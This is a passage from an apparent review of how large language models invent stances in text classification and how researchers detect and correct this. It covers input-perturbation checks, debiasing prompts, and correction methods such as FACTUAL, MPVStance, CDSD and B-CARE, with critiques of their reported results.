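Results from related tasks suggest that reasoning helps only modestly. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested ten models on five kinds of text classification, including sentiment and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved the larger models' results by 1% to 3%. More elaborate methods often did no better than a plain prompt, and very long reasoning could lower performance.

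Some evidence suggests that reasoning reduces bias in hiring decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 percentage points for gender and race, compared with 6 to 12 points in an earlier study that used the same résumés. They consider this consistent with the earlier study's finding that chain-of-thought reasoning reduces the bias, though the difference could also come from the choice of models. When they compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model without reasoning training, they found the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions, but involving different attributes.

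There is little evidence on how current reasoning models handle stance. Li, Ning and colleagues turned off the models' thinking in their 2026 comparison. Rerunning the same Chinese conversations with thinking on would show whether GPT-5.6 still assigns a stance to so many neutral messages.

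## Detecting and correcting invented stances

A model's rationale can look sound without showing what determined the label. To find out, an analyst has to change the input and see whether the label changes, which takes only a few extra queries. Correcting a whole dataset's labels takes more work. Researchers have tried to do it with instructions, a second trained model, and several rounds of self-checking.

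### Four checks on a single answer

The easiest check is to have the model quote the exact words that support its label, then search the text for them. This would have caught the supposed mention of Joe Biden in the tweet about Republicans. It would not have caught the mistake about Donald Trump, because the words the model quoted, "stupid attacks", were in the text. They referred to attacks by Trump's critics, which the model's label did not reflect.

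Someone therefore still has to judge whether the quoted words support the stance. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for finding unsupported claims in generated text, counts a claim as supported only if a careful reader would naturally infer it from the source, without assumptions or outside information. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, adds that the question provides context but never evidence. That rule suits stance detection, because the question always names the target. But *VeriTrail*'s ban on outside information is too strict, because it would rule out "against" for the tweet that alludes to Bernie Sanders's three homes. The three-step test for fair inference allows public facts about the target.

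Swapping the target's name for another shows whether the label depends on who the target is, but the new name has to fit the sentence. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test sentence, modeled on P-Stance, in which "Real Democrats" celebrate the grassroots movement to support X. If X is Trump, a model could reasonably read the sentence as sarcasm. Masking the name avoids this problem, but using the same placeholder for everyone makes a text about two people hard to follow. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which deals with evasive answers by politicians, also tries numbered placeholders to distinguish people. Neither swapping nor masking detects errors that a model makes with every name.

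The analyst can also keep the target and replace the text with something unrelated, such as a library's opening hours, so that the right answer is neutral. If a model repeatedly answers "favor", it is getting the stance from the target or the prompt. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can recognize a change of subject and still invent stances for texts that discuss the target. In the 2026 tests by Li, Ning and colleagues, all five models had an F1 for neutral at least 13 points lower on the Chinese conversations than on VAST, where most neutral examples pair a text with an unrelated target.

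Finally, the analyst can reverse the text's stance with as few edits as possible. If "a sugar tax would save lives" becomes "a sugar tax would cost lives", the label should change from favor to against. If it doesn't, the model is relying on something the edit left in place. A second test changes the tone but not the stance, so the label should stay the same.

Both tests need good rewrites. Li and colleagues asked three researchers to check a sample of 500 texts rewritten by GPT-3.5. Of the rewrites meant to reverse the stance, 88.8% followed the instructions, as did 91.3% of those meant to change only the wording and emotion. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) uses rewrites with the opposite sentiment, but each model writes, selects and classifies its own, so a wrong label may come from a bad rewrite rather than a misreading.

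#### The circumcision tweet again

The model labeled this tweet "favor", although the tweet attacks a pro-choice advocate and its wording supports only "neutral" on abortion. The table shows how an analyst could investigate the model's label. The last check adds a stance on abortion because the tweet has none to reverse.

| Check | Change | Right answer | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
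| Quotation | Ask for the words that show support for legal abortion | There are none | "A prochoice advocate" is in the tweet, but describes the person under attack |
| Masking | Change "prochoice advocate" to "free speech advocate" | Neutral | If "favor" disappears, the word "prochoice" probably produced it |
| Swap | Change "prochoice" to "prolife" | Neutral | A switch to "against" means that the label follows the word |
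| Unrelated text | Replace the tweet with a library's opening hours | Neutral | "Favor" points to the target or the prompt |
| Added stance | Add "Abortion should be illegal." | Against | "Favor" means that the model disregards an explicit statement |

These checks could help separate the two remaining explanations for the error, association and preference. If "favor" turns into "against" when the advocate is changed to "prolife", association is more likely. If the model answers "favor" regardless of the text, a preference is possible, but so is a learned expectation about what people usually write on abortion.

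A label can also change by chance. If a model outputs "favor" 80% of the time and "neutral" 20% of the time for the same input, two runs will produce different labels 32% of the time. The analyst should therefore run the original and each altered version several times and compare how often each label appears.

### Telling the model to ignore its bias

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Li and colleagues tried one warning that a sentence's sentiment may differ from the author's attitude to the target, and another that told the models to leave out their own attitude. The table shows the spread of recall before and after each warning, measured within tone groups (Bias-SSC) for the first and within targets (Bias-TPB) for the second.

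| Dataset | Model | Bias-SSC, sentiment warning | Bias-TPB, attitude warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.13 → 23.75 | 22.64 → 21.87 |
| SemEval-2016 | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 17.80 → 19.24 | 17.59 → 16.37 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.72 → 23.48 | 5.43 → 5.79 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 23.36 → 24.86 | 9.09 → 8.94 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.70 → 30.53 | 28.44 → 26.77 |
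| VAST | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 16.87 → 19.63 | 7.76 → 4.86 |

The sentiment warning made LLaMA-2's recalls less even on all three datasets. The attitude warning did slightly better on average, but its effect varied widely and unpredictably by target. On tweets about the feminist movement, it reduced the spread of LLaMA-2's recalls from 24.41 to 14.75 and raised F1 by 5 points. On tweets about atheism, the spread grew from 15.12 to 25.76 and F1 fell by almost 10 points.

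Results for somewhat newer models are similar. On 270 Thai tweets collected by Sermsri and Panboonyuen, a debiasing prompt lowered GPT-4's Bias-SSC from 21.7 to 18.3 and raised its F1 from 70.8 to 71.9. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) studied a different bias, models' tendency to associate themselves with good qualities. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased did very little to reduce it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no improvement. No published study appears to have tested such instructions for stance on the leading models of 2026.

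Some recent instructions give specific rules instead of a general warning, which doesn't explain what a biased answer would look like. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) has guidelines for labeling the stance of requests to chatbots. If someone calls the immigration debate exhausting and asks for an explanation, the request is labeled neutral, because an emotive tone isn't a stance by itself. The guidelines don't treat a question about "the climate hoax" as neutral, because the term presupposes a position.

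The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has the model decide first whether the text discusses the issue, then whether it takes a position, and only then which one. The model must answer neutral if the opposite stance is equally plausible. It also reports whether the text discusses the issue, so an analyst can separate irrelevant texts from those that discuss it without taking a side. This procedure is close to the three-step test and may work better than a warning, but Niu and Zhang found that a cautious prompt can also make a model miss real stances.

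### FACTUAL: a second model that corrects the label

Li and colleagues' remedy, FACTUAL, corrects a language model's output without changing the model. The language model reads four solved examples and the text, then writes a rationale and a label. A much smaller model, RoBERTa-base, takes the text, rationale and label and produces a new label. Because FACTUAL needs only the language model's output, it can correct the output of commercial models whose internals are secret.

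The small model learns from texts with gold labels. To keep it from learning the usual shortcuts, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two kinds of counterfactual text for the training set. An original text might be "Clinton's health plan will finally help families like mine", with the label favor.

- **Same stance, different wording and emotion.** "It's infuriating that families like mine had to wait so long for Clinton's plan" is still in favor. GPT-3.5 also reworded the target. Li and colleagues call these counterfactuals non-causal, because the changes shouldn't affect the label.
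- **Opposite stance, few changes.** "Clinton's health plan will badly hurt families like mine" is against. These are the causal counterfactuals.

The first kind should teach the small model that tone can change without the stance changing, and the second that a small change in meaning can reverse the stance.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right labels a low probability. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right label of text i, then

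loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A text adds 0.22 to the loss if the model gives its correct label a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if that probability is 0.2. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the original texts and on each kind of counterfactual.

The published formula for the reversed texts has no minus sign. If it uses the new labels, minimizing it would teach the model to avoid the right answer, so the missing sign must be a misprint. If it uses the old labels, the formula makes sense because minimizing it would push the model away from the old stance, but it doesn't specify whether the new stance is the opposite or neutral. The procedure is also unclear for neutral texts, which have no opposite stance. The prompt only asks GPT-3.5 to express "a reverse attitude".

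#### Results and ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on SemEval, where the training and test tweets were about the same targets:

| Version | F1 | Bias-SSC | Bias-TPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with solved examples, uncorrected | 73.32 | 18.08 | 13.47 |
| FACTUAL | 76.16 | 11.31 | 7.74 |
| Without any counterfactual texts | 70.39 | 12.92 | 11.83 |
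| Without the changes of wording and emotion | 74.08 | 14.36 | 11.80 |
| Without the reversed texts | 71.71 | 10.22 | 10.21 |

FACTUAL improved all three figures. The counterfactual texts were essential, because a corrector trained only on the original tweets made GPT-3.5's labels less accurate. The two kinds of counterfactual text also seem to have different effects. Removing the changes of emotion made recall vary more within tone groups, while removing the reversed texts lowered accuracy.

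The pattern is less consistent on VAST. Bias-SSC for GPT-3.5 was 13.25 with the full method and 17.27 without any counterfactuals, but 26.48 or 22.25 when only one kind was missing. It is hard to see why training on one kind of counterfactual should be worse than training on none. The ablation table for P-Stance can't be used to check this because it repeats the SemEval numbers. In the main P-Stance results, removing all the counterfactuals lowered F1 only from 84.20 to 83.92.

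FACTUAL also made the results depend less on the prompt's wording. Across three wordings, GPT-3.5's Bias-TPB ranged from 13.47 to 25.88 without correction and from 7.74 to 8.77 with it.

The benefit was smaller on new targets. When Li and colleagues trained the corrector on five SemEval targets and tested it on the sixth, GPT-3.5's average F1 rose only from 71.54 to 72.52. F1 rose by almost 9 points for Donald Trump but fell by about 4 points each for the legalization of abortion and for climate change. Without counterfactual texts, the average dropped to 61.39. On VAST, F1 rose from 70.14 to 79.98. But RoBERTa trained on VAST without a language model's help reached 73.18, so part of the gain probably comes from learning patterns in the dataset, such as its random pairs.

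A correction method trained on gold labels also learns the annotators' mistakes. FACTUAL changed the label of the circumcision tweet from "favor" to "against", which Li and colleagues count as a success because it matches the gold label. But the tweet supports neither label, so the correction replaced one invented stance with another. The lower Bias-TPB may also overstate the improvement, because a corrector could achieve it partly by learning which stances are common for each target, without interpreting the texts more accurately.

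Adding more counterfactual texts isn't always better. *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* (2026), which applies the idea to traders' comments, found that the best amount depends on how good the model already is.

#### ThaiFACTUAL

Sermsri and Panboonyuen adapted the method to Thai politics and called their version ThaiFACTUAL. Their counterfactual texts replace one politician with another and keep the tone. On the 270 tweets, ThaiFACTUAL had a Bias-SSC of 9.8, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4 alone. Its F1 was 73.5, compared with 70.8 for GPT-4 alone. On politicians absent from its training data, the F1 scores were 65.2 and 56.4, respectively.

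The paper doesn't specify which language model ThaiFACTUAL corrected, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference between models. It also doesn't report how many of the 270 tweets went into training.

In one example, a tweet praises Pita Limjaroenrat, an opposition politician, and expresses happiness about his vision for Thailand. The counterfactual replaces his name with that of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, and the heading describes the change as a shift from support to neutral. That is right if the target is still Pita, whom the new tweet doesn't mention. If the target is now Thaksin, the tweet clearly supports him, and a neutral label would teach the corrector to ignore a real stance.

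### MPVStance: eleven questions about the answer

A model can also correct itself without training on labeled texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MPVStance*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The model labels the text and explains its choice.
2. It writes eleven questions about its own answer. They cover facts, logic, context, counterexamples, relevance to the target, neutrality, expert opinion, sentiment, values and bias, strength of the stance, and ambiguity.
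3. It retrieves documents for each question and uses them to write an answer.
4. It compares these answers with its original explanation and revises the explanation.
5. It gives a final label.

They tested the procedure on difficult parts of VAST with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy without and with the procedure.

| Type of text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
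|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit stance | 68.5 → 75.8 | 69.3 → 77.6 | 70.1 → 77.7 |
| Several topics | 65.2 → 74.3 | 66.1 → 76.0 | 67.3 → 76.2 |
| Several stances | 63.3 → 73.1 | 64.2 → 75.5 | 65.7 → 78.3 |
| Quotations | 70.5 → 78.5 | 71.8 → 80.4 | 72.2 → 80.6 |
| Sarcasm | 65.1 → 73.9 | 66.4 → 76.8 | 68.0 → 78.2 |

MPVStance's accuracy gains of 7 to 13 points are substantial, and quotations and sarcasm are where models confuse someone else's opinion with the author's. But the paper presents these gains as evidence that MPVStance reduces hallucinations, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model can become more accurate by finding stances it used to miss while inventing as many as before. The implicit-stance group can't reveal invented stances, because by definition it contains only texts with a stance. Any method that makes a model answer "neutral" less often has an advantage on that group.

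The neutrality question may have that effect. Its stated purpose is to prevent a neutral label when the text implies a clear stance. As worded in the appendix, however, the question is whether the answer maintains "an unbiased and neutral stance" in interpreting the text. This confuses a neutral reader with a neutral text, so it could push a model toward or away from a neutral label.

In the paper's main example, a tweet acknowledges that scientists talk about climate change a lot but calls the economy and healthcare more pressing. The model first labeled the tweet "neutral" toward the claim that climate change is a real concern, then changed its answer to "against" after the eleven questions. The paper treats this change as a correction, but someone can think that climate change is a real concern and still put healthcare first. By the three-step test, "neutral" was the better answer, and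 the procedure led the model to assign a stance that the tweet doesn't establish.

In ablations with Mistral on VAST, the procedure reached an F1 of 81.5 without the verification questions. Asking them, as the full procedure does, raised F1 by 1.6 points to 83.1, while asking irrelevant questions instead, such as the population of a capital city, lowered it by 5.8 points to 75.7.

Removing the retrieved documents lowered the score by 0.8 points on VAST and about 1.3 on SemEval. The documents' modest benefit suggests that selective background can help where Nguyen and Kim's general articles did harm, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

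### CDSD: a quick judgment and a slow one

A later system by the same lead author, Cognitive-Driven Stance Detection (CDSD), draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Zhang and colleagues first ask a model for an immediate label and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.6, or if the text is complex or emotional, they ask the same model to reason step by step and give a second label and confidence.

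CDSD combines the two judgments with Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities for the three labels. For a judgment with confidence c, it assumes the model would choose the right label with probability c and each wrong label with probability (1 − c)/2. Suppose an emotional tweet gets a quick "favor" with confidence 0.6 and a slow "against" with confidence 0.8.

| Possible true label | Chance of a quick "favor" | Chance of a slow "against" | Product | Posterior probability |
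|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Against | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.24, gives the posterior probabilities. Their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.10 (with natural logarithms). Since this is above CDSD's threshold of 0.5, the model reviews its answer, without human involvement, by checking whether the stance would change without the emotional words, the vague expressions or the rhetoric. It also does this if the two judgments focused on different words.

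The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are a poor fit for detecting invented stances. The formula lowers the probability of neutral after every judgment for a side, even when the judgments contradict each other. Here, two conflicting judgments lowered it from 0.33 to 0.08. But when one reading of a text points to favor and another to against, the most likely explanation may be that the text doesn't establish either stance.

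The method also treats the two judgments as independent, although the same model makes both. If tone misleads the model twice and it answers "against" with a confidence of 0.8 each time, the posterior for "against" rises to 0.97 and the entropy is far too low to trigger a review. Something similar happened with the sarcastic text "Oh sure, because listening to scientists has never worked before". In the quick judgment, the model mistook the negative tone for opposition to climate science, and in the slow one it missed the sarcasm. It had focused on similar words both times, so it never reconsidered.

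Even so, CDSD scored well, reaching an F1 of 84.3 on VAST with Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the slow judgment lowered F1 to 77.8, and removing the reconsideration lowered it to 80.5. The Bayesian step contributed 2.3 points.

To test reliance on tone, Zhang and colleagues deleted emotional words from VAST texts. CDSD's accuracy fell by 2.4%, compared with 4.5% to 8.2% for most of the other methods based on language models. This is some evidence that its labels depend less on tone. But emotional words can also carry the stance. Deleting "disaster" from "this plan is a disaster" removes the opinion, so a careful reader would change the label to neutral. Without people rechecking the altered texts, it's unclear how much accuracy a perfect reader would lose.

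### Fictional names, abstention and human review

Replacing politicians with fictional people is much simpler. Elbouanani and colleagues used this replacement as the control in their name-swap study and also propose it as a remedy. It made the models' sentiment labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The models still rated Russian and other non-Western names somewhat lower, so some bias remained.

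Replacing the name needs no labeled texts, unlike FACTUAL, and it removes what the model has learned about the politician instead of asking the model to ignore it. But it also removes useful knowledge. Without Sanders's name, nobody can connect the tweet about three homes to its target. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge this loss of context, and they tested the method on sentiment, not stance. The method suits texts that discuss the target directly and contain few other clues to the person's identity. It doesn't work for targets like abortion, where there is no person's name to replace.

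Another option is to let the model decline to answer. "Neutral" means the text takes no discernible position, whereas declining means the model can't determine the position. A prompt should offer both. Dubreuil and colleagues made the mistake of offering only "favor" and "against." The analyst can also discard the answers most likely to be wrong, using the model's stated confidence as one guide, but a biased model can state high confidence in wrong answers.

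Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, get a second model to assess the text without seeing the first model's label. It rates the evidence for each possible stance from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct). The risk of an error is then

risk = highest rating of any other label − rating of the chosen label

If a tweet is rated 1 for favor, 1 for against and 2 for neutral, a "favor" label has a risk of 1 and a "neutral" label has a risk of −1. The same ratings can be reused for any number of models.

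Sabbaghan and Caragea tested this on labels from Phi-4, Mistral Small and Gemma 3 for four datasets, with Llama 3.3 70B as the second model. The riskiest 20% of labels contained 41.1% of the errors, compared with 37.5% when they ranked the labels by the first model's own probabilities. But on tweets about COVID-19 measures, ranking by those probabilities worked better for all three models.

B-CARE's average AUROC was 0.735. AUROC is the chance that a ranking puts a random wrong label above a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average fell to 0.710 when the second model was shown the label it was checking, and to 0.638 when the first model rated the evidence itself. Using a second model therefore mattered more than hiding the label from it, although part of the difference may come from Llama being the largest of the four models. This gives reason to doubt methods like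 MPVStance and CDSD, in which a model reviews its own work.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 250 wrong. At B-CARE's average rate, the 200 riskiest labels would include about 103 of the errors, leaving about 147 among the other 800. If people corrected all 103, accuracy would rise from 75% to about 85%. If the analyst discarded the 200 texts instead, about 82% of the remaining labels would be right, but the totals could be off because the discarded texts are probably not typical.

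Of these remedies, only human review can also reveal a mistaken gold label, provided that the reviewers don't repeat the annotators' habits. Reviewers should see the text and the target before they see the model's label, and should have "neutral" and "can't tell" as separate options. If they are looking only for invented stances, they can skip every text that the model labeled neutral.
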